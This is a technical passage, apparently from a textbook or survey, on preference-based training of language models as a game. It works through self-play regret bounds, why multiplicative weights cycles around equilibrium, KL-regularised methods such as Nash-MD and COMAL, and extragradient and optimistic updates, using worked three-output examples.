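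The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of possible outputs. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln n is about 1,080, and about 216,000 rounds would guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.1. But every round requires the expected payoff of every possible text, which nobody can compute.

Swamy and colleagues also consider the case where each round provides a single comparison between two outputs drawn from the policy. The learner scores each of the two as its result divided by its probability of being drawn, and scores every other output as zero. Rare outputs get larger scores when they are drawn, which makes the estimate right on average. The learner must also occasionally choose an output completely at random. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√T, but in the standard analysis of this estimator it grows with the square root of the number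 of outputs. The guarantee is therefore useless for text unless the learner can generalise from one output to similar ones.

If people judge the pairs, the developer can't collect a judgement after every update. Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while it produces a batch of pairs, having people judge the whole batch, and then updating the policy. Regret still vanishes in the long run if the batches grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

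### Splitting regret over decision points

Poker programs face the same difficulty, since a full poker strategy is also far too large to treat as one option among many. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which places a small separate learner at every decision point. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping each learner's regret low keeps the regret of the whole strategy low, so self-play can compute an equilibrium. They used the method to solve simplified versions of limit Texas Hold'em with as many as 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

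Poker learners' payoffs are called "counterfactual" because the learners weight the payoff at each decision point by the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. A model writing text doesn't need this weighting, because only its own earlier choices determine the text so far.

The theoretical version of SPO runs multiplicative weights over the possible next tokens at every history φ, which is everything the agent has produced so far. The payoff of a token a is Q_t(φ, a), the expected result of the final comparison against the current policy if the agent adds a to φ and then follows that policy.

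To see why local learning is enough, take any fixed rival policy π and compare its payoff against π_t with the payoff of π_t against itself. Imagine a text whose first h tokens come from π and the rest from π_t. As h rises from 0 to the full length H, the text changes from one written entirely by π_t to one written entirely by π, and each extra token changes the expected payoff by a local amount. Adding up the changes gives

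C(π, π_t) - C(π_t, π_t) = Σ_h E[Q_t(φ, π) - Q_t(φ, π_t)],

where φ is the beginning of a text written by π, up to position h, and Q_t(φ, π) is the average of Q_t(φ, a) when π chooses the token. The rival is the same in every round, so the chance that it reaches a given φ is also the same in every round. Summed over the rounds, the difference at each φ is therefore exactly the regret of the learner at φ against the rival's choice there.

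Swamy and colleagues bound each local regret by 4√(T log|A|), where |A| is the number of possible tokens. There are H positions, so the total is at most 4H√(T log|A|), and the reduction turns this into an approximate equilibrium with an error of

8H√(log|A| / T).

Each learner chooses among 50,000 tokens instead of 10^470 texts, but the bound is weaker. For texts of 100 tokens, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 takes about 170 million rounds, compared with 216,000 for a learner that could handle whole texts. Each of these 170 million rounds would also have to update every partial text. The result shows that improving one token at a time can lead to equilibrium. However, a worst-case bound for tables doesn't help predict the training time of a neural network, which adjusts many histories at once through shared parameters.

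When outputs have several steps, the agent plays the average policy by picking one of the T policies at random and using it for the entire output. This differs from taking a plain average of the policies' next-token probabilities at each step. Suppose one policy always writes "red rose" and another always writes "blue sky". The equal mixture writes each half the time. After the word "red", however, a plain average gives equal weight to the second policy's next-word probabilities, even though that policy never starts with "red". It may therefore produce texts that neither policy would write, such as "red sky". The correct average weights each policy by its probability of producing the text so far.

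### Why the current policy circles the equilibrium

All of these guarantees cover the average of the policies produced in training. The latest policy may be no closer to equilibrium than the first. To see why, assume that there is an equilibrium policy p* that plays every output with positive probability, and measure the distance to it by the KL divergence

KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(y) ln(p*(y)/π(y)).

This measure is reasonable because a small divergence guarantees low exploitability. An inequality in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) implies that exploitability in the preference game is at most √(2 KL(p*, π)).

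Substituting the multiplicative-weights update into the definition gives the change in one round:

KL(p*, π_{t+1}) - KL(p*, π_t) = ln Z_t - η C(p*, π_t).

Every output that p* plays earns exactly zero against p*, and here p* plays all of them. So C(p*, π_t) = 0 whatever π_t is, which leaves

ln Z_t = ln Σ π_t(y) exp(η u_t(y)).

Because the exponential function is convex, this is at least η Σ π_t(y) u_t(y), which equals η C(π_t, π_t) = 0. Equality holds only if all outputs have the same payoff, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. From any other starting point that gives every output nonzero probability, each update moves the policy further from equilibrium.

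In the three-output example, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Starting from equal probabilities, one update with η = 1 raises the divergence from 0.0872 to 0.0917. Further updates with the same step size give the following values.

| Updates | Policy (A, B, C) | KL divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability of the current policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
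| 10 | 40%, 54%, 6% | 0.129 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 73%, 22%, 5% | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.042 |
| 30 | 55%, 11%, 34% | 0.199 | 0.151 | 0.016 |
| 37 | 19%, 40%, 41% | 0.266 | 0.205 | 0.015 |

The policy moves towards B because B does well against an even mixture. Once B is common, A does well because it beats B, and once A is common, C does well because it beats A. After 37 updates, B and C are about equally likely, as they were at the start, but A has fallen from 33% to 19%. The policy has gone around the equilibrium once, and its divergence has tripled.

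The average policy over the same 37 updates is about (0.49, 0.32, 0.19), close to the equilibrium. Taking the logarithm of the update shows why. The difference between two outputs' total payoffs over a stretch of training depends only on how much their relative probability changed from start to end. If the policy returned exactly to its starting point, all outputs would have the same payoff against the average policy over that loop, so the average would be an exact equilibrium.

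In the table, the current policy's exploitability falls by a third in the first ten updates, although the policy is moving away from equilibrium the whole time. A developer who monitored exploitability and stopped there would think training was converging.

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. For a small step size η, the increase per update is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs. Dividing η by ten makes the increase per update a hundred times smaller, but each trip around the equilibrium takes ten times as many updates, so the increase per trip is about ten times smaller.

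In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears and the policy circles forever at a constant divergence. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general form of this for two learners in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every option. From almost every starting point, the pair of policies returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The proof uses the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. Learning preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. A conserved quantity, which for multiplicative weights amounts to the KL divergence, keeps every path bounded. Poincaré's recurrence theorem (1890) then implies that almost all paths return.

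The same authors showed that the result holds for a broad family of algorithms that includes a form of gradient ascent, so choosing a different learner from that family doesn't help. You can't detect the problem from regret, because in continuous time these learners' average regret falls as 1/T, faster than the usual guarantee of 1/√T, even while their policies cycle.

The theorem covers "almost every" starting point, so it does not settle what happens in self-play, where the two learners start out identical. Such pairs make up a vanishingly small part of all possible pairs. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) analysed a single policy playing against itself. They used the replicator equation, a model of natural selection that describes multiplicative weights in continuous time, and proved that the divergence is again constant and that paths again recur.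 With three options in a cycle, every path that gives each option some probability, apart from the equilibrium itself, is a closed loop that repeats exactly.

With steps of ordinary size, two learners spiral outwards just as one does. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that they move away from an equilibrium that uses every option and towards policies that neglect some of them, even when the step sizes differ or decrease over time. *Hedging in games* (2020) quantifies this for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The players' combined divergence reaches 20 after a number of rounds proportional to 1/η². If it is split equally between them, each then plays its rarer side with probability about one in two billion. The divergence continues to grow at least in proportion to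 η√T.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers learners that see only the results of sampled actions, which is closer to real training. It finds that, despite the sampling noise, learners with fixed step sizes also drift towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability.

A developer who wants a single good policy at the end can average the policies or change the update, such as by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy or by using a prediction of the opponent's next move. Swamy and colleagues recommend optimistic mirror descent, which uses such a prediction, when the last policy needs to converge.

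### When some outputs are never worth playing

The equilibrium of a real preference game will rarely include every possible output, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. Boone and Piliouras proved that, in continuous time, the probability of any output that is not part of any equilibrium falls to zero. How the probabilities of the remaining outputs change depends on the starting point.

They illustrate this with rock, paper, scissors and a fourth option, fork, which loses heavily to the other three. When the payoffs are rescaled to preferences, rock could beat scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beat rock 55% of the time, while all three always beat fork. If all four options start with a probability of 1/4, fork's probability falls to zero and the policy converges to the equilibrium, in which the other three have a third each. If rock starts at 3/16 and paper at 5/16 instead, fork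 still disappears, but the policy keeps cycling among the other three. Convergence in the first case depends on rock, paper and scissors starting with exactly equal probabilities, which would not happen in a real training run. In general, self-play quickly learns to avoid bad answers but keeps cycling among the good ones if none of them beats the rest.

If one output beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), there is nothing left to cycle among. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that convergence in continuous time is possible only when the game has a single equilibrium that always plays one option. They call this "a fairly restrictive requirement", and it is for zero-sum games in general. But the preference game meets it whenever there is a Condorcet winner, as a developer would expect for a question with a clearly best answer.

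The result carries over to ordinary updates with small steps. Let a* beat every other output by a payoff of at least Δ, and let q be its current probability. Its payoff against the policy is then at least Δ(1 - q), so the numerator of its growth factor adds at least ηΔ(1 - q) to the logarithm of its probability. The normalising term ln Z_t subtracts at most 1.25η²(1 - q), because the payoff of a* is small when it is mostly compared with itself, and the other outputs have a combined probability of only 1 - q. The probability of a* therefore rises in every round and tends to 1 if η is less than 0.8Δ.

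With only A and B in the example, A beats B 60% of the time. Each update with η = 1 multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by exp(0.2), about 1.22, so 35 updates raise the probability of choosing A from 50% to above 99.9%. If A won only 51% of the time, the same increase would take about 345 updates.

When there is a clear winner, the average policy lags behind the current one because it still includes the early policies. After 100 updates in the two-option case, the average policy plays B 3.7% of the time, while the current policy plays it about twice in a billion. So the last policy is the better one to keep when there is a clear winner, and the average is better when there is a cycle. A developer's prompts usually include both kinds.

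Swamy and colleagues proved that even the average converges faster in this case, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Their condition is stronger than the existence of a Condorcet winner. The best policy must beat every other one by at least Δ, and no two of the others may differ by more than Δ in their direct comparison. A more general version allows a group of nearly tied best policies. With n policies and T rounds, the bound on the error is

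(1 + 2n ln T) / (ΔT).

The "fast" bound depends on n itself rather than its logarithm, so it can be worse for many rounds. With ten policies and Δ = 0.2, it gives 0.093 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.043 from the general bound for multiplicative weights. After a million rounds it gives 0.0014, compared with 0.0043. If the policies were as numerous as the set of possible texts, the fast bound would never be better in practice. Its proof is more informative than the formula, because it shows that the probability of each inferior policy decays exponentially.

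### The practical version of SPO

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO in 2024, mostly on simulated robots. The experiments used small networks and automatic judges, so they are now of historical interest, but they clearly show the behavior the theory predicts.

The experiments used a different version of the algorithm from the one in the theorems. The agent keeps a queue of its recent trajectories (complete records of what it did in an episode), usually between 10 and 100 of them. Each new trajectory receives its average payoff against the queue as a reward, then replaces the oldest one. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on these rewards. Each trajectory's reward is divided equally among its time steps, which sped up learning considerably in practice. This does not change which policies are optimal, because the total reward stays the same.

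This amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that changes with the policy, so old rewards go out of date. In the experiments with the longer queue, Swamy and colleagues cut the agent's store of past experience from a million steps to 100,000 so that it would not learn from comparisons with opponents that no longer existed.

The practical version returns the single policy that did best on validation data. The guarantee for the average does not cover that policy. Choosing this way is sensible when there is a clear winner, but in a cycle the policy that looks best depends on which opponents the validation data contain.

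The queue also works only when every episode has the same task. Comparing answers to different prompts isn't useful, so for language models Swamy and colleagues proposed, but did not test, drawing several outputs for each prompt and rewarding each with its average payoff against the others.

### What the experiments found

Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play agent throughout with one trained on a reward model. To make the test fair, they let the reward model keep learning from new preference comparisons during training. Freezing it partway through, which is closer to standard RLHF, made the second agent's results consistently worse.

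The first test used three options whose preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier crowd of three types. Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups. SPO came very close to the equilibrium in each case, while the reward-model agent usually settled on a single option. SPO's figures are averages of its choices over all 50 million training steps, with a queue of 1,000. They confirm the theorem about the average but don't show how close the final policy was to the equilibrium.

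The second test showed the circling directly. The agent controlled the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface, and the judge compared the positions where two episodes ended. Measured as an angle around the starting point, a position lost to any position up to 45 degrees ahead of it in one fixed direction of rotation. The judge also preferred positions further from the starting point, up to a distance of 10. Every direction therefore lost to another one, and by symmetry an equilibrium policy should end up in all directions equally often, well away from the starting point.

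During training, the robot's final position swept around full circles with a radius of about 10. Averaged over time, these positions match the equilibrium. But at any moment the robot favoured a particular direction, and an opponent that aimed for the slice ahead would have beaten it. The pattern held in all ten runs. A developer who stopped training and kept one policy would have got a robot that walks off in an arbitrary direction, which is much the same problem as with the reward model.

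When the judge preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model agent across a range of simulated control tasks. It needed about a million comparisons, while the reward-model agent needed 2.5 million. This setting should favour a reward model most, because a score explains the preferences, but it also gives self-play a clear winner to converge to.

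Random errors in the verdicts were more of a problem. When Swamy and colleagues reversed each verdict with a fixed probability, SPO did about as well as the reward-model agent on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Fitting a reward model averages over many comparisons, which removes some of the noise, while SPO passed each verdict straight to the learner. A preference model fitted to the same verdicts might average out noise similarly without imposing a ranking, but Swamy and colleagues left that for later work.

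In the last test, the preferences favored as much total reward as possible, provided that the reward from the final quarter of the episode stayed below a limit. The ideal agent therefore collects as much reward as it can for three quarters of the episode and then restricts itself. SPO consistently learned to exceed four times the limit over the whole episode, which an agent can do within the constraint only by treating the last quarter differently. The reward-model agent often failed to do this. However, its reward model scored each step from the current state and action alone, so it could not directly represent a limit on a running total. A model that scored whole trajectories could, because these preferences contain no cycle. The result is therefore evidence against scoring steps one at a time, and does not show that self-play beats reward models in general.

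## Holding the learner near a reference policy

Self-play circles the equilibrium because nothing pulls the policy back towards it. Researchers working on game-playing programs solved this problem by drawing the policy towards a reference policy. In 2021, Julien Perolat and colleagues described regularised Nash dynamics, which penalises both players for departing from the reference policy. They used it in 2022 to train DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego. In 2023, Samuel Sokota and colleagues published a related method, magnetic mirror descent. They call the reference policy the magnet because every update draws the learner towards it.

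Munos, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later worked with colleagues to apply the same idea to preferences over text. Standard RLHF already has a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, and their work puts that penalty into a game.

### The penalised game

Let μ be the reference policy and τ the strength of the penalty. The payoff becomes

C_τ(π, π′) = C(π, π′) - τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Each player's payoff decreases with its own distance from μ and increases with its opponent's. The game is still symmetric and zero-sum, so a policy's payoff against itself is zero. An equilibrium policy of this game is called a regularised equilibrium, written q below.

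The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose that q and q′ were both equilibria. Neither could lose to the other, so they would tie, and both would be best replies to q. But KL divergence is strictly convex, so the payoff against q is strictly concave in the player's own policy and has only one maximum. Therefore q and q′ are the same policy. Munos and colleagues give a different proof, which also covers many prompts at once.

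Maximising the payoff against q gives a formula that q itself must satisfy:

q(y) = μ(y) exp(C(y, q)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution of standard RLHF has the same form, with the reward of y in place of C(y, q). The regularised equilibrium is therefore what RLHF would produce if the reward for each output were its expected payoff against the finished policy. If C is a difference of values, V(a) - V(b), the two are identical.

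The formula also limits what training can change. An output that μ never produces keeps zero probability, and every other output keeps some probability. Payoffs lie between -1 and 1, so the odds between two outputs can change by a factor of at most exp(2/τ). With τ = 1, this factor is about 7.4, which is very small for a language model whose good answers may start out thousands of times rarer than its usual ones.

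### From circling to spiralling

With infinitely small steps and no penalty, multiplicative weights circles at a constant KL divergence. On the penalised game, the logarithm of π(y) grows at the rate C(y, π) - τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)), minus the average of this quantity over π. Substituting that rate into the definition of the divergence gives

d/dt KL(q, π) = -C_τ(q, π) - τ KL(q, π).

The first term is never positive, because no policy beats q in the penalised game. The second is negative everywhere except at q. The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(-τt), and the policy spirals in towards q instead of circling it.

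With steps of ordinary size, the penalty has to outweigh the outward drift. Close to the equilibrium, one update multiplies the divergence by about

(1 - ητ)² + η²ω²,

where η is the step size and ω is the speed at which the policy circles. In the three-output example, ω² is about 0.04. Without a penalty, an update with η = 1 multiplies the divergence by 1.04. With τ = 0.1 it multiplies it by 0.85, so a full circuit of about 28 updates reduces the divergence roughly a hundredfold. With τ = 0.01 the factor is 1.02, and the policy still spirals outwards. A weaker penalty therefore needs smaller steps, and here η = 0.1 would be small enough.

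Magnetic mirror descent has a general guarantee of this kind, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* restates. Each update maximises the payoff against the current policy, minus penalties for distance from the magnet and from the current policy. This is ordinary mirror descent (the family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights) on the penalised payoff, with a slightly smaller step. If η is at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in the opponent's policy, every update divides the divergence from q by at least 1 + ητ. For the payoff C, L is at most 1. With τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the divergence therefore falls by at least about 1% per update, or tenfold about every 231 updates.

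### What the penalty costs

The learner now converges, but to the equilibrium of the regularised game rather than the original one. The table gives this equilibrium for the three-output example when μ plays each output equally often. Exploitability is measured in the original game, without the penalty.

| τ | Regularised equilibrium (A, B, C) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0%, 37.7%, 30.3% | 0.118 |
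| 0.1 | 42.3%, 41.2%, 16.4% | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 49.4%, 34.3%, 16.4% | 0.003 |
| towards 0 | 50.0%, 33.3%, 16.7% | 0 |

With τ = 1, the policy has barely moved from the reference, whose exploitability is 0.133. As τ falls, the policy approaches the equilibrium of the original game, or the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ if there are several.

Holding the learner near the reference policy also makes it sometimes play an output that is clearly worse. Suppose only A and B are available, 60% of judges prefer A, and the reference policy plays each half the time. The learner then plays B 12% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 45% of the time with τ = 1.

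We can bound the loss for any game. Since no policy π has a positive penalised payoff against q,

C(π, q) ≤ τ [KL(π, μ) - KL(q, μ)] ≤ τ KL(π, μ).

An opponent that stays close to the reference policy can therefore gain very little. The guarantee is much weaker against an opponent that always submits the same text y, because KL(π, μ) is then log(1/μ(y)). If y has 100 tokens and μ gives each a probability of about 37%, this logarithm is about 100. With τ = 0.1 the bound is then 10, which is uninformative because the payoff cannot exceed 1. τ would have to be below 0.01 for the bound to fall below 1.

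### Nash-MD step by step

Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues designed for the penalised game, mixes the reference policy into both the opponent and the starting point of the update. Each round has three steps:

1. Form the geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1-ητ) μ(y)^(ητ). This is a weighted average of the logarithms of the two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.
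2. Work out each output's expected payoff against an opponent that plays m.
3. Take a multiplicative-weights step from m, so that π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η C(y, m)).

In the three-output example, suppose the current policy plays A, B and C in the ratio 16:4:1, with τ = 0.1 and η = 5. Then ητ = 1/2, so the mixture's proportions are the square roots of these, 4:2:1. Against this mixture, the payoffs are 0 for A, -0.029 for B and 0.057 for C. The new policy plays A 57% of the time, B 25% and C 19%.

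The KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls from 0.27 to 0.07 in this round. All of the improvement comes from the mixing, which lowers the divergence to 0.05 before the payoff step overshoots and raises it to 0.07. Early in training, most of the improvement comes from the pull towards μ, and the steps have to shrink before the payoffs can move the policy accurately to the equilibrium.

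Munos and colleagues prove that for every round

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 - ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. They state the theorem for the preference probability P instead of C. Because C = 2P - 1, doubling the payoff doubles the penalty that goes with it, so their τ is half the τ used elsewhere in this section.

The proof combines two inequalities. Mixing in the reference policy gives

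KL(π*, m) ≤ (1 - ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + ητ [KL(π*, μ) - KL(m, μ)].

The step from m then changes the divergence by at most η[1/2 - P(π*, m)] + 2η², where P(π*, m) is the probability that π* wins against m. Adding the two inequalities combines the penalty terms from the first with the win probability from the second, giving η[1/2 - the penalised payoff of π* against m]. That payoff is at least 1/2 because π* is the equilibrium, so this expression is at most zero and can be dropped from the bound. The terms combine this way only because the opponent in the second step is the same mixture that appears in the first.

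With a constant step size, the inequality stops giving progress once the divergence reaches 2η/τ. This isn't just a weakness of the proof. If π_t is already the regularised equilibrium, Nash-MD plays against a mixture of it with μ and usually moves away again. The step size therefore has to fall, and Munos and colleagues use η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), which gives

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

In the first round ητ equals 1, so the mixture is μ itself and the starting policy has no effect. That is why the starting policy does not appear in the bound.

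The bound applies to the final policy, so the developer has to keep only the current policy and the reference. It doesn't depend on the number of outputs, but it grows quickly as the penalty weakens. With τ = 0.1 in the table above, which is 0.05 in the theorem, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes 320,000 rounds. With τ = 0.01 in the table, it takes 32 million. Hoeffding's lemma, used earlier for multiplicative weights, would replace 2η² with η²/8 and divide both figures by 16.

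The independence from the number of outputs is also of limited use. To limit the gain of an opponent that submits a single rare text y, the developer has to make τ inversely proportional to ln(1/μ(y)), and the number of rounds then grows with the square of that logarithm. For text, developers can only approximate the algorithm, as with ordinary multiplicative weights.

### Is the mixture opponent necessary?

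Mirror descent on the penalised game also takes its step from the mixture m, but uses payoffs against the current policy π_t. The rate that Munos and colleagues could cite for this version at the time, from Shani and colleagues (2024), depended on the inverse of the smallest positive probability in the reference policy μ. If μ were uniform over texts of 100 tokens, that inverse would be about 10^470. Nash-MD's bound has no such term, which Munos and colleagues presented as an advantage of changing the opponent.

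Later analysis removes most of that advantage. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that mirror descent against the current policy converges exponentially fast, with a bound that has no term for the smallest probability. In the units of P, if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), every update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 - ητ/2. For the example with τ = 0.1 in units of C, this guarantees a tenfold reduction about every 925 updates. The guarantee for magnetic mirror descent, which also plays against the current policy, is about four times faster and also has no term for the smallest probability.

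The proof shows why the current policy is a good enough opponent. The payoffs used in an update are slightly out of date because the policy changes during the update. The resulting error is limited by how far the policy moves, and the two KL terms offset it when the step is small relative to the penalty. Unlike Nash-MD, this method stays at the regularised equilibrium after reaching it, so its steps don't have to shrink. On current theory, the simpler opponent is therefore preferable, at least when policies are tables of probabilities and payoffs are exact.

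### Moving the reference policy

A developer who wants the original equilibrium could make τ very small. According to Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, setting τ in proportion to the permitted error ε gives an approximate equilibrium in roughly 1/ε² updates. Alternatively, the developer can keep a larger penalty and move the reference policy. The learner solves the penalised game around μ, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) and regularised Nash dynamics all use this idea, which comes from Nemirovski's 2004 conceptual prox method.

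The formula for q explains why it works. Solving the penalised game is equivalent to taking a multiplicative-weights step from μ with step size 1/τ, but using payoffs against the new policy instead of the old one. Near equilibrium, an ordinary step multiplies the divergence by 1 + η²ω², while a step that uses the new policy's payoffs divides it by the same factor. The divergence should therefore fall about fivefold each round in the three-output example with τ = 0.1, which matches the observed reduction.

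| Games solved | Policy (A, B, C) | KL divergence from the original equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.0872 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 42%, 41%, 16% | 0.0146 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 50%, 36%, 14% | 0.0031 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 52%, 33%, 16% | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 51%, 33%, 17% | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but it gets closer as it does. Exploitability falls more slowly than the divergence and barely falls in the second round.

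The divergence falls in every round for any game and any τ. If p* is an equilibrium of the original game, taking logarithms in the formula for q gives

KL(p*, q) = KL(p*, μ) - KL(q, μ) - C(p*, q)/τ.

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, since p* never loses on average. COMAL's main theorem builds on a version of this result. The distances between successive policies add up to a finite total, so the steps must shrink to zero, and a policy that the procedure leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* uses a slightly different argument. As long as the divergence from the nearest equilibrium stays above some positive level, every round reduces it by at least a fixed amount, so it must eventually fall below that level.

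COMAL's theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every output the initial policy can produce. This assumption, which Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call mild, fails whenever a prompt has a clear best answer. It also fails for most real prompts, because language models can produce gibberish that no equilibrium would include. The theorem's conclusion still holds when one output beats all the others. Then p* always plays the winner, and summing the equation over all rounds shows that the winner's total payoff against the successive policies is finite. Its payoff must therefore tend to zero, which can only happen if the probability that the policies play it tends to one. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* states its theorem without this assumption, requiring only that the initial reference policy give every output positive probability.

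Neither theorem gives the number of rounds needed. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* claims a "linear convergence rate", meaning exponentially fast convergence, but this rate applies to each penalised game and not to the sequence of games.

### Solving each game only approximately

In practice the learner stops each penalised game early. The main theorem for the practical version of *Magnetic Preference Optimization* assumes that the number of updates per game goes to infinity. An appendix adds a result for approximate solutions, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N after N games. But this result assumes that the function behind the distance measure is smooth, and the entropy function behind KL divergence is not smooth as probabilities approach zero. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues say the earlier method needs exact solutions and present their own treatment of approximate solutions as the first.

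The theorem does cover KL divergence, and requires the error in game t to be at most c²/(9t⁴) for a constant c. Since mirror descent converges exponentially fast, the number of updates per game has to grow only with the logarithm of t. However, c is extremely small. In the three-output example with a uniform start, it is about 3 × 10^-15, so the first game would have to be solved to within about 10^-30. The theorem shows that exact solutions are unnecessary, but its tolerance is too small to help a developer decide when to move the reference.

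### COMAL's synthetic test

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared several methods on three outputs, a, b and c, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every method started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Most of the earlier methods failed to settle:

- Mirror descent without a penalty moved away from the equilibrium, as the cycling proof predicts.
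- Iterative IPO and SPPO, two methods for training language models on their own comparisons, did much the same. With enough samples, an exact round of iterative IPO is a step of mirror descent, and SPPO approximates one.
- Iterative DPO, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, jumped between policies that almost always gave a single answer. Each round found the answer that beat the previous one.

INPO, which penalises moving away from a fixed reference policy, converged, but to the regularised equilibrium. With the test's settings (τ = 0.1 in units of P), the formula for q puts this equilibrium at about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), and an opponent that always plays c beats it 53% of the time. COMAL used the same penalty but moved the reference every 25 updates over a run of 5,000, and was the only method to reach the original equilibrium.

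The test did not include Nash-MD, although Nash-MD's theorem implies that it would also have stopped at the regularised equilibrium. Because the test used only three outputs and plentiful samples, it checks the theory but is little evidence about neural networks. INPO's 3-point disadvantage against the best possible opponent is also small compared with that of the methods that circled. It might not matter to a developer, who could also reduce it by lowering τ.

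### When to leave the reference policy in place

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* treats the gap between the two equilibria as a failure to capture people's true preferences, which is correct if the judge's verdicts match those preferences. Munos and colleagues had two reasons for the penalty. First, a preference model is likely to be more accurate on outputs similar to its training data, which often came from the reference policy. Second, the developer may already know that the reference policy is safe.

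Moving the reference gradually removes both protections. COMAL's penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves over many rounds. The procedure converges to the equilibrium of the preference model, which reflects the model's mistakes about text that no person compared. If the preference model is reliable everywhere, as in the synthetic test, the developer should keep moving the reference. If the model is learned, the developer should make each move only after people have compared enough of the new policy's outputs to show that the model still predicts their choices.

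## Updates that look one step ahead

A KL penalty stops the policy from circling the equilibrium, but it also moves the equilibrium. Another remedy keeps the original game but measures the learner's payoffs against a different opponent. In self-play, every update responds to the current policy. But the opponent is that same policy and changes in the same update, so the response is already out of date. The learner can instead predict the policy after the next update and respond to that.

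### A trial step and a real step

Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 does this with two steps per round:

1. Take an ordinary multiplicative-weights step to a trial policy, m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η C(y, π_t)).
2. Measure the payoffs against the trial policy, go back to π_t and apply them there, so that π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η C(y, m_t)).

In the three-output example, the policy starts from equal probabilities, with η = 1. The trial step gives (0.310, 0.379, 0.310) for A, B and C. B is now more common, which raises A's payoff from -0.067 to -0.048 and lowers C's from -0.067 to -0.103. Applying the new payoffs to the original policy gives (0.319, 0.379, 0.302). The KL divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0872 to 0.0828, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.0917.

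The fall and the rise are almost the same size, and the algebra shows why. If the equilibrium policy plays every output, the change in divergence over one round is

ln Σ π_t(y) exp(η C(y, m_t)) ≈ η C(π_t, m_t) + (η²/2) × (variance of the payoffs under π_t).

In the plain update, the opponent is π_t itself, so the first term is zero and only the outward drift remains. In the look-ahead update, the first term is negative because the trial policy beats the current one by about η times the same variance. The total is then about -η²/2 times the variance.

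Close to the equilibrium, each extragradient round in this example multiplies the divergence by about 0.96, so a tenfold reduction takes about 59 rounds. The plain update multiplies it by about 1.04. If the step size η is above 5, the policy also spirals outwards under extragradient.

The method also approximates, with little compute, the solution of a penalised game around the current policy. Solving that game exactly is equivalent to taking a step with payoffs measured against the new policy. In this example, the exact solution is (0.320, 0.377, 0.303), and one trial step comes within 0.002 of it. Nemirovski's 2004 mirror prox method extends the extragradient idea to distance measures such as KL divergence.

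### Reusing the last measurement

Extragradient needs two sets of payoffs per round, and for a language model every payoff comes from generating text and having it judged. Optimistic updates save one of the two. They form the trial policy from the payoffs measured in the previous round:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η C(y, m_{t-1})).

The real step is unchanged. The name refers to the assumption that the old payoffs will predict the new ones, which is reasonable if the policy changes slowly.

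In the example, the first round of the optimistic update is identical to extragradient because there is no earlier trial policy to use. After the second round, the divergence is 0.0781 with the optimistic update and 0.0785 with extragradient, so the saving doesn't worsen the result here. Large steps are riskier with the optimistic update, which becomes unstable near the equilibrium at about η = 2.9.

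### A faster guarantee for the average

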